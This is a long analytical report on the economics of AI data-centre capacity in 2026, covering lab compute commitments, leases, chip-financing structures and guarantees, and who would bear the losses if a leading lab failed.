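Meta has also considered renting computing capacity to Anthropic, which suggested a lease in June 2026. The New York Times reported in July that the deal could be worth $10 billion over two years. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) adds that Anthropic wanted an option to cancel early, as it has with SpaceX. The talks were at an early stage. A source told CNN that the reported sums were speculative, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026). Neither company appears to have announced a deal or an end to the talks by early December.

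Even at the reported price, the lease would bring Meta $5 billion a year, under 4 per cent of what it plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. It matters more as a sign of what Meta could do with the rest of its capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told shareholders in May that other companies asked almost every week to buy compute from Meta for more than it had paid. He said Meta still had a use for its machines but could sell compute if it ever felt it had overbuilt. Fortune (2026) reported that he confirmed in July that Meta planned to enter the cloud business. Zuckerberg was answering investors worried about his spending, so he had reason to stress the offers, but the SpaceX contract makes them credible.

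SemiAnalysis argues that if Meta's own AI lab does not work out, Meta can still sell compute in several ways, at better margins than the roughly 30 per cent gross margin of a company that only rents out bare machines. It predicted that a $10 billion deal with Anthropic would start this business. Selling to ordinary companies would take longer. eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions* lists what Meta would first have to provide, including billing, technical support and security certifications. Large labs that rent whole buildings need little of this, but there are few of them, so Meta has few possible customers for its biggest sites.

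SemiAnalysis also observes that the option of renting out spare capacity makes it easy for Meta to keep signing contracts for more compute. This is a weakness in the view as a whole, because companies that expect to rent their excess to a rival build more than they would if they had to bear the risk alone. SpaceX could rent out Colossus 1 because Anthropic was short of compute. If Meta, SpaceX and a few cloud companies all had spare data centres in the same year, they would be competing for the same two or three tenants.

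### How much the leaders could absorb

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the leading labs' share of the world's compute, warning that the figures were more tentative than its usual data. OpenAI had disclosed that it rented 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had a little over a million. Together with xAI, the two labs used between 20 and 30 per cent of the world's operating compute. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by Nvidia and others were already running.

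Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch guesses that their frontier labs use only half of that share. The rest goes to Google's cloud customers and to the systems that choose which advertisements and posts users see. The five labs together therefore used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic alone used 15–20 per cent. Smaller labs, companies that run open-weight models and developers of AI for images, robotics and biology probably used much of the remainder.

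Judging by these shares, the leaders could easily take over a smaller competitor's machines. If two leaders together hold 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, they add as much as xAI had, about 4 per cent, in about seven weeks.

Epoch also works out how long such growth could last. If the two leaders start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year, reaching 20% × (4/3)^t after t years. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. Epoch calls this a naïve illustration, and the result depends heavily on the starting share and the gap between the growth rates, as the table shows.

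| Years from the start | Start at 20%, leaders ×4, world ×3 | Start at 15%, leaders ×4, world ×3 | Start at 20%, leaders ×3.3, world ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% | 24% |
| 3 | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| 4 | 63% | 47% | 29% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% | 32% |

There were good reasons to expect fast growth in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of the year. But OpenAI planned slower growth for 2027. It forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, and if that means 12, its power capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, down from three.

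The leading firms' growth helps the owners of unwanted capacity only when those firms add more work than other users give up. If Anthropic outbids an image-generation company for a site, the amount of compute in use stays the same, and the image company has to look elsewhere or do without.

Epoch warns that the leaders cannot keep this pace once they use most of the world's compute, because they can then grow only as fast as the total. For compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with better chips. Even doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7 per cent of today's world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' compute will grow more slowly, though Epoch expects models to keep improving.

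In 2026 a data-centre owner who lost a tenant could turn to companies that were growing much faster than the industry. But if two labs later used 80 per cent of all compute and one of them failed, no other company would be large enough to replace it quickly.

### Shortages and limits on building

The surviving labs are more likely to rent a failed rival's site if they cannot get new ones in time. If Morgan Stanley's forecast of a shortage through 2028 is right, a small lab that failed in 2027 would free up its machines while buyers still wanted more. The failure of a large lab might make the forecast wrong, because the forecast demand includes that lab's plans.

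Building a data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Nebius ran into delays on a site in New Jersey where the developer had promised the first 50 megawatts within four months. Knuhtsen et al. estimate that it took ten or eleven months, which they consider very fast.

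A campus planned for Oracle in New Mexico has faced a combination of obstacles. The developers planned to generate power on site with gas turbines at two plants, and applied for permits for each plant to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules apply. State regulators found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which emit far less but still need gas, and the state refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land. Local opponents slowed each step, and the regulator received about 7,155 comments. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and her colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

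The research firm IDC (2026) argues that power, land and permits now come before model development in the competition between labs, and that the Colossus 1 data centre matters mainly because it already had them. By this argument, a new tenant would want the site even if it planned to replace every chip.

Such limits have reduced total supply less than the headlines suggested. Knuhtsen and her colleagues wrote their article to rebut a widespread claim that companies would delay or cancel half of the American capacity due in 2026. The claim came from an estimate by the firm Sightline Climate that only 5 of an expected 12 gigawatts were under construction. The SemiAnalysis team found from satellite images that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. The team's forecast for the hyperscalers' own sites had changed by only about 1 per cent in six months.

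Most of the cancelled projects existed only on paper. Companies had asked the Texas grid operator for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. The team judged that 311 gigawatts of this was phantom demand from data centres. Developers lose little when they drop such a project because they usually haven't ordered any equipment.

Local opposition has grown since the article appeared in June 2026. The article could dismiss the proposed bans on new data centres at the time because the places involved had almost none. Maine, for example, had less than 5 megawatts planned. The halts that MacCarthy reports in Texas and New York are much more serious, because Texas is one of the main places where companies want to build. A lasting halt there would raise the value of operating sites and could leave a half-permitted site without a buyer.

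### What happens to demand when a lab leaves

Consolidation can reduce demand for compute even if every user stays in the market. Suppose labs A, B and C each use 100 units of compute, 60 for inference and 40 for training and research. A unit costs $1. Each lab's users pay $90, and its investors add $10.

If Lab C closes and its users split evenly between A and B, inference demand stays at 180 units. If A and B don't change their training plans, training demand falls from 120 units to 80. Total demand then drops from 300 units to 260, leaving 40 units of capacity unused.

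However, A and B now each collect $135 from users and spend $90 on inference. With $10 from its own investors, each has $55 left for training, up from $40. If both spend all of it, training recovers to 110 units. It returns to 120 only if C's investors also move their money to A and B.

| What happens after C closes | Inference | Training | Total | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 180 | 120 | 300 | 0 |
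| A and B keep their training plans | 180 | 80 | 260 | 40 |
| A and B spend all their extra income on training | 180 | 110 | 290 | 10 |
| C's investors also fund A and B | 180 | 120 | 300 | 0 |
| Investors stop funding all labs; A and B spend all their users' money | 180 | 90 | 270 | 30 |

Labs can spend no more on compute than they receive from users and investors. Consolidation lowers demand by whatever the survivors keep as profit and whatever investors take out of the industry. With less competition, the two surviving labs may well keep some of the extra income, and they have less reason to race. But a survivor that believes a larger training run will produce a much better model will want C's machines as soon as it can pay for them.

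The gap is larger when there are fewer labs and when they use more of their compute for training. If n equal labs each use a share s of their compute for training, closing one leaves s/n of the total idle until the others expand. That is 13 per cent in the example. It would be under 7 per cent with six labs, and 20 per cent with three labs that used 60 per cent of their compute for training.

The Colossus 1 rental avoided this problem because xAI kept training at Colossus 2. The industry kept all its training programmes, and Anthropic added inference work. A complete shutdown would be a harder test of the view that surviving firms will take over the capacity, but no lab of xAI's size has yet shut down.

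### Other buyers of cheap compute

Customers other than the surviving firms could also use the failed firms' capacity. More than half of the world's compute already serves users other than the five leading labs. If rents fell, smaller labs could train bigger models, and companies that host open-weight models could cut their prices and win customers who find the leading labs too expensive. Epoch thinks demand for open-weight models may already be growing quickly.

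Researchers would also gain access to machines that only the richest labs could afford before, probably for the few years that the chips remain useful. If disappointment with today's models caused the crash, many researchers might use that time to try other designs, without pressure to turn each result into a product. Some of those designs might need far less compute, which would help AI research but hurt the data centres' owners. Governments could also rent capacity for public research or defence, though they buy slowly and often have strict security requirements.

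All these buyers are small next to a frontier lab. A research team with $10 million a year can run about 570 GPUs continuously at $2 an hour, or about 2,300 at 50 cents. At the lower price, around 220 such teams would be needed to fill a one-gigawatt site with half a million GPUs. Their rent would come to $2.2 billion a year, which would cover the $0.9 billion running cost and leave $1.3 billion towards the $7.6 billion the owner needs each year for the chips and the building. The owner would therefore keep the machines on but lose most of the investment.

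A fall in rents could also keep weaker labs in business. A lab can cut its training and research within months, but cloud companies need years of use to recover the cost of the inference capacity they build for it. In a downturn the lab could stop training, serve its existing models on cheap compute and wait for investors to return, while the cloud companies would bear most of the loss. This works only for labs that are free to rent at the new price, not for those bound by take-or-pay contracts.

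A crash that made compute cheap could also leave many small AI companies unable to buy it, because venture capital firms often pay start-ups in instalments and can stop if they lose confidence. University and government budgets are steadier, but cheaper GPUs would not increase them. Surplus capacity is therefore easiest to sell when one lab fails for its own reasons, such as a poor model, and the rest of the industry is still growing.

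## The view that the greatest risk is the failure of a leading AI lab

When a small lab closes during a shortage, larger labs want its machines, but the closure of a leading lab removes the most likely customer for spare capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic already use a large share of the world's compute, and cloud companies and developers have ordered far more because of what the two have agreed to pay. Commentators who hold this view worry more about how few customers will pay for data centres than about how many data centres companies are building. They also worry about the lenders, who have treated those customers' promises as security.

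### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made its compute commitments public. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) took its $518 billion figure from an early version of the prospectus, and that figure was soon out of date. In the version of 10 November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute and supporting infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

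Parts of that total are much firmer than others. Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the previous version is conditional or can be terminated, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Some suppliers still have to find financing, buildings or permits. The cloud company Lambda, for example, loses $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment if it cannot secure the lease on its facility.

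Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay for computing capacity. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of June customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at a yearly rate. If revenue stayed at that level, the computing payments due over the following twelve months would exceed it, even before salaries. That would be a sharp change, since revenue rose 47 per cent in that quarter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile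 of its forecasts.

Developers borrow against the leases that AI labs sign. According to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started by June 2026, but had spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year.

OpenAI is a private company and publishes less. In August 2026 the technology writer Ed Zitron, a harsh critic of the AI industry, estimated that OpenAI needed more than $800 billion by the end of 2030 to meet its compute commitments. He based this on a Wall Street Journal report of $750 billion in planned spending and on analysts' notes about OpenAI's suppliers, so the total combines binding contracts with plans that OpenAI could cut. OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. Zitron estimates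 that it will have to raise $100 billion to $200 billion nearly every year until 2030.

He doubts that anyone will supply it. Of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026, $110 billion came from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SoftBank has since borrowed $10 billion against its OpenAI shares, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Nvidia's investment in OpenAI will probably be its last. Amazon rents compute to OpenAI and Nvidia makes many of the chips OpenAI runs on, so part of what they invest comes back to them as sales. If they stopped investing, they would lose some of those sales.

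OpenAI's suppliers depend heavily on it. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that about 45 per cent of its $625 billion backlog of signed orders came from OpenAI. Zitron cites analysts who expect OpenAI to bring Google, Amazon and Microsoft over $126 billion of cloud revenue in about a year and a half. He adds that the chip maker Cerebras gets 50 to 70 per cent of its revenue from OpenAI.

Zitron describes three ways OpenAI might end, and stresses that he is speculating. It could run out of money and close, it could merge with Anthropic, or Microsoft could absorb it. If Microsoft took over, he expects it to cancel OpenAI's contracts with Google, Oracle and Amazon and serve ChatGPT's users from its own data centres. A rescue could therefore empty many other data centres even if the users stayed. Microsoft could easily drop the contracts only if it bought the business out of bankruptcy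 without them, because a buyer of the whole company also takes on its obligations.

### What a lease is worth when the tenant fails

Anthropic's contracts with the cloud companies differ greatly from its lease with SpaceX. In October Anthropic disclosed that it would pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with those from June, which let either side give notice after three months. Now neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. After those dates, either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

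| | Google, Amazon and Microsoft | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | at least $276.2bn, used or not | up to $120.5bn, about $3.1bn a month at full delivery |
| Anthropic needs less compute | Anthropic keeps paying | Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic goes bankrupt | the clouds lose the unpaid remainder, less what creditors recover and what new tenants pay | SpaceX loses about three months' rent ($9.3bn) at most, then needs a new tenant |

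A take-or-pay contract protects the landlord much better against a tenant that wants less compute than against one that has no money. A bankrupt American company can reject a contract it no longer wants, and the landlord then claims damages as an unsecured creditor, behind lenders who hold collateral. For leases of buildings, the law also caps the claim at the greater of one year's rent and 15 per cent of the remaining rent, up to a maximum of three years' rent.

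Suppose a lab fails with eight years left on a data-centre lease at $1 billion a year. The landlord can claim $1.2 billion of the $8 billion. If unsecured creditors recover 30 cents on the dollar, the landlord receives $360 million, and recovering any more of the lost rent depends on finding another tenant.

Landlords with short leases have less to lose because lenders will not advance much against three months of rent. SpaceX borrows on its own credit. A developer with a fifteen-year lease to a lab can borrow most of the cost of a building, but the developer still owes the debt if the lab fails. A long lease can therefore look safest to a lender while the lab is healthy and lead to the largest loss if it fails. Prepayment protects the landlord better. The neocloud Nebius has signed deals under which customers pay roughly 50 to 60 per cent of the equipment's cost in advance, and Nebius keeps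 that money if they fail.

SpaceX relies on the compute shortage instead. It told the American securities regulator in June that it could "easily" move the capacity to other customers if Anthropic left. It may have to prove this in 2027 even if no AI lab fails. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 at a much higher price than it pays under its multi-year contracts, and it intends to replace this kind of capacity as its long-term sites open. Cape Fear Advisors therefore expects SpaceX to be the first supplier that Anthropic drops.

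### One default, followed through a chip financing

The longer contracts depend on layers of debt, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one example in detail. In June 2026, investors led by the asset manager Apollo, with Blackstone and several banks, agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, helped arrange the deal.

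A special-purpose company that exists only for this transaction borrows the money from the investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the equipment that secures it.

The debt has three tranches, or layers with different rights to repayment. The A1 tranche is $6 billion and pays one percentage point more than US government bonds. The A2 tranche is $24 billion and pays 5.75 per cent. The B tranche is $4.5 billion and pays 8.5 per cent, because its holders receive nothing until A1 and A2 lenders have all their money back. An Apollo business provided $800 million of equity, which ranks below all three tranches, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg.

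Broadcom protects the A1 and A2 lenders with a backstop, a promise by a stronger company to cover part of a debt or lease if the original payer defaults. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. After a sale, it pays whatever the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to $29 billion. The B lenders have no backstop. The 2.75-point gap between the A2 and B interest rates gives a rough upper limit on the value of this protection, about $660 million a year on the A2 debt, because part of the gap reflects the order of repayment.

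Suppose that Anthropic defaults just after the last racks arrive, before it has repaid any of the debt. The racks cost $35.3 billion, the sum of the debt and the equity. If they sell for half of that, all $17.7 billion goes to the A1 and A2 lenders, who are owed $30 billion. Broadcom pays them the remaining $12.3 billion. The B lenders lose their entire $4.5 billion, and the equity investors lose everything.

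A later default causes much smaller losses, because the rent has already repaid part of the debt. If the rent repays the debt in equal yearly sums at an average interest rate of 6 per cent, and the tranches shrink at the same pace, $21.9 billion remains after two years, made up of $19 billion of A1 and A2 and $2.9 billion of B. The table gives the losses in billions of dollars, ignoring legal costs and missed interest.

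| When Anthropic stops paying | Racks sell for | Broadcom | A1 and A2 lenders | B lenders | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 31.8 (90% of cost) | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| At the start | 17.7 (50%) | 12.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| At the start | 8.8 (25%) | 21.2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| At the start | 0 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| After two years | 17.7 (50%) | 1.3 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| After two years | 8.8 (25%) | 10.2 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

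The A1 and A2 lenders lose money only if the racks are almost worthless or Broadcom cannot pay. In effect they have lent to Broadcom, which bears the risk of a fall in TPU resale prices. The lenders also count on the chips' residual value (what someone will pay for them after the first lease), which suggests that the debt may shrink more slowly than in the example and that losses after two years could be higher. Broadcom could reduce its loss by taking over the lease and waiting for a better market, if it had a use for the machines or a tenant.

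Broadcom has since agreed to support a larger deal. In October Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley lined up $63 billion for Broadcom chips that Anthropic will lease from 2027, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters report. About $43.5 billion is senior debt, which Broadcom supports against a fall in the chips' value on terms it has not published. The junior layer is about 31 per cent of the financing, up from 13 per cent in the June deal, so the chips can lose more of their value before Broadcom has to pay, but the junior lenders have more to lose.

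Anthropic will also borrow up to $42 billion directly from Broadcom to lease its chips, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, another Reuters report. Telecom suppliers such as Lucent made similar loans to their customers before the crash of 2001. Broadcom (2026) described the June financing at its launch as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 that would serve labs including OpenAI. At the price of the first deal, the platform would need up to $700 billion. Moody's, the rating agency, considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals in a short time.

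### Google's and Nvidia's guarantees

Google has also backed the loans for five of the buildings that will house the TPUs. Project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. They will lease it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which will supply it to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the loss. At Lake Mariner, a site that TeraWulf is developing with $3.2 billion of debt, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the ten-year lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. In return for its backing, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares.

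Google's promise covers the rent, but the backstop at Lake Mariner takes effect only when each lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the building. They charge 7.75 per cent there, well above the A2 lenders' rate, and Epoch AI suggests this is partly because of construction delays and the limits on Google's support. If a lab failed halfway through construction, the lenders would have the least protection when the site was hardest to sell.

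Nvidia has made a similar promise on a much larger scale. OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a planned 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, which SB Energy will build with backing from SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia. If OpenAI abandoned the lease, SB Energy would look for another tenant at the same price. If it found none, it would sell the site, and Nvidia would make up any shortfall in value, to a maximum of $105 billion once the first phase is complete. The guarantee does not cover rent or unfinished buildings. Zitron thinks these limits make it less useful than it sounds. SB Energy has never built a data centre, he writes, and at OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, only three of eight buildings were ready after two years.

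Nvidia may extend such support to the whole market. In August it signed preliminary agreements with six investment firms, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. According to SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026), Nvidia could choose to guarantee up to a quarter of it, or $125 billion, and could decline projects it considered too weak. SiliconANGLE's analysts take the offer as a sign that lenders do not yet trust the resale value of GPUs on its own.

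They also question how much safety investors gain from spreading their money over many such loans. A fund that holds fifty loans is poorly diversified if all fifty data centres rent Nvidia systems to the same few labs, because a single failure would affect them all at once. The analysts think that new financing would make a crash less likely before 2029 but more likely in 2030. They raised their estimate for 2030 from 20 to 30 per cent, on the condition that the deals close, because more borrowing now means more capacity that will need paying customers later. The analysts based these percentages on their own judgement, not on a model.

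### Signs of strain in late 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In August, Zitron wrote that OpenAI would need to reach $60 billion of annualised revenue within three months to compete with Anthropic, and that a miss would be the first domino to fall. OpenAI missed that target, but its annualised revenue still rose by about 25% between mid-August and the end of November, and two flat months after such fast growth are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

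Share prices fell sharply over the same weeks. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 per cent on 5 November, leaving it about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about the financing of AI projects, the returns on them and the politics of data-centre construction. Chip makers did worst, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November. Lower share prices make raising equity more expensive for companies and weaken shareholders such as SoftBank that have borrowed against their stakes.

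CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds whose survival Gartner doubts, shows how little financial margin a company has when it borrows to serve a few large customers. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was $2.6 billion, more than twice that of a year before, and it paid about a quarter of that, $640 million, in interest. It spent $9.4 billion on equipment and buildings and lost $626 million. Its backlog was $104.2 billion. OpenAI's contract is worth $22.4 billion over five years, and Microsoft and Google also rent CoreWeave machines on OpenAI's behalf, according to Zitron. He writes that OpenAI may take up to 360 days to pay its bills, so if it ran short of cash, the effect could take months to appear in CoreWeave's accounts.

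CoreWeave says a typical five-year contract earns enough to repay the debt on the machines it covers, which should reassure its lenders as long as its customers pay. It has also rented out A100 chips, a design from 2020, until 2029 at what it calls an attractive price. It raised about $18 billion in the second quarter alone. Elon Musk, whose own company competes with neoclouds for tenants, wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depend on AI data centres, and predicted mass failures among neoclouds. If he is right, the neoclouds will struggle to finish what they have promised to build. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that suppliers who lose their financing may deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

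Anthropic's listing is the best evidence against an early failure. It raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover all payments due to its suppliers over the next year, with about $10 billion left over. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed 17 per cent above their issue price on a day when American indexes were at seven-month lows. Zitron had expected Anthropic's finances to put investors off and make a listing harder for OpenAI. Investors were not put off, but OpenAI could still find it harder to list now that they have bought shares in its faster-growing rival.

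### Whether the guarantors can bear the loss

Defenders of the financing argue that a lab's failure would hurt the companies best able to absorb it. Epoch AI says this is true of the Anthropic deals because Broadcom and Google have long records and many sources of income, so lenders can trust them to pay in conditions that would ruin a young lab. Both companies also profit when labs buy more TPUs, so it is reasonable for them to carry some of the risk. Investors put $4.5 billion into the B tranche without any guarantee, which suggests that some professionals considered Anthropic a fair risk at 8.5 per cent.

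The argument holds up well for a single default. Even if the racks sold for a quarter of their cost on the first day, Broadcom would owe $21 billion, and no bank or insurer holding senior debt would lose money. Google, as a guarantor, could also use a data centre that it had to take over, which a lender might not want.

Guarantees offer less protection if a leading lab fails for reasons that affect the whole industry, because the guarantors would have to pay while their own sales were falling. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. Google invests in Anthropic, designs chips for it, provides its cloud computing and guarantees buildings that house its machines. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose the value of its shares, much of the $121.3 billion in cloud payments and some of its TPU sales, and then have to cover Fluidstack's rent. Nvidia's $105 billion promise in Ohio is about half its revenue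 for the 2026 fiscal year, and a default by OpenAI would probably coincide with a slump in GPU orders. The same slump would lower the resale value of chips, so the guarantees would cost most when many owners were selling.

Suppliers can also keep adding guarantees. Broadcom has already promised $29 billion and agreed to support up to $43.5 billion of senior debt, a total of as much as $72.5 billion for a single lab. A guarantor's accounts show little of this until it has to pay. The industry's strength therefore depends on how many more guarantees Broadcom and Nvidia make before a large one is first called, which is what Moody's warned about.

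### Banks, insurers and pension funds

The debt reaches savers by several routes. Banks bought the A1 tranche of the June financing, and the A2 buyers included Athene, Apollo's life-insurance business. Athene likes high-grade debt because such debt matches what the insurer will owe policyholders decades from now. By early June the arrangers had passed about half the debt on to other institutions. Pension funds take part mainly through shares and private-credit funds.

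These loans alone are too small to bring down the financial system. The two Broadcom deals and the five data-centre loans come to about $113 billion. If Anthropic failed and the lenders and guarantors recovered half, they would lose about $56 billion. American banks hold more than $2 trillion of equity, and most of the loss would fall on other lenders and guarantors. OpenAI's suppliers and the hyperscalers have also borrowed, so the full exposure is much larger, though nobody has published a complete count.

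Central bankers are more concerned about what would happen alongside the defaults. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited estimates that companies would spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years and raise about half of it externally, mostly as debt. It warned that if asset prices fell, losses on this lending could increase the risks to financial stability, because AI companies had become more closely tied to credit markets and to one another. The Bank did not forecast a crisis, and it wrote before the chip financings of 2026, which strengthened these ties.

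A lab's failure would probably affect most households through the stock market first and through loans later. Lenders would treat one lab's failure as a warning about the others and charge them more or stop lending to them. SiliconANGLE's analysts point out that credit can tighten this way while every GPU is still in use. A developer that has to refinance at that point may default even though its tenant pays on time.

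### Customers of the local utility

Electricity customers can lose money without having invested anything. To connect a large data centre, the local utility may have to build power lines, substations and sometimes power plants, and it recovers the cost through its rates over several decades. If the data centre closes or never opens, the regulator usually lets the utility collect the remainder from its other customers.

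Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines for one campus and recovers it over 30 years at 8 per cent, or about $44 million a year. If the tenant fails after five years and nobody replaces it, each of the utility's million customers pays about $44 a year for the next 25 years. A new power station for the same campus would cost several times as much as the lines. Power and chip commitments can differ widely in length even when nobody fails. Global Data Center Hub notes that some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

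Regulators have begun to protect electricity customers with a form of take-or-pay. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission required new large data centres in the area served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. They must also show that they can afford these payments, and pay a fee if they cancel. Such rules work well against speculative projects and tenants that shrink. But like any other take-or-pay contract, they offer less protection if a tenant goes bankrupt, unless the utility holds a deposit or a guarantee from a solvent parent. Customers near a good site run less risk than those near a remote one, because another company is more likely to want the connection and pay for it.

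### Nationalising a failed lab

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two labs might never earn enough for their shareholders but are too useful to the public to disappear. They propose that the state take over a failed lab and split it in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and its computing operations would become a regulated utility, like a water or power company. Investors and executives would get no generous payout. They add that public ownership would stop rivals from duplicating each other's training runs and so reduce the demand for compute.

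Some readers of the essay on Schneier's website objected that taxpayers would be rescuing a bad investment, that the government already runs a deficit of $1.9 trillion, and that someone would buy the failed lab's assets anyway. Others did not trust the current administration to run AI for the public good. Schneier and Sanders anticipate some of these objections by insisting that shareholders take their losses first.

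The nationalisation plan does not cover the lab's contracts, which would largely determine its cost. Congress manages a research budget of about $200 billion a year, and Anthropic alone owes its suppliers $70.7 billion over the next twelve months. If a nationalised lab honoured such commitments, taxpayers would be rescuing Google, Amazon and Broadcom's lenders along with the researchers. If the government instead took over the lab through bankruptcy and rejected the contracts, it could keep the models running on a fraction of the machines at market rents. The landlords would then lose about as much as if the lab had closed.

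## How much of a data centre can be used by someone else

Lenders' losses when a lab defaults depend largely on what the next user will pay for the equipment. The Broadcom financing covers only chips, and a whole site holds its value better than chips alone. If $26 billion of computing equipment loses value evenly over six years, and $11 billion of buildings and plant does so over 20, each is worth about $9 billion after four years. The buildings and plant then make up about half of the site's value, up from about 30% at the start.

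### Power, land and buildings

A power connection is useful to almost any tenant. In March 2025, Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reported an estimate by analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen that Microsoft had abandoned projects totalling 2 gigawatts over six months. The analysts mainly attributed this to Microsoft's decision not to support further training work for OpenAI. Reuters also reported that Google took over capacity outside the United States and Meta inside it. Microsoft was giving up leases and planned projects, apparently without installed chips, so both companies could fit out the sites to their own designs.

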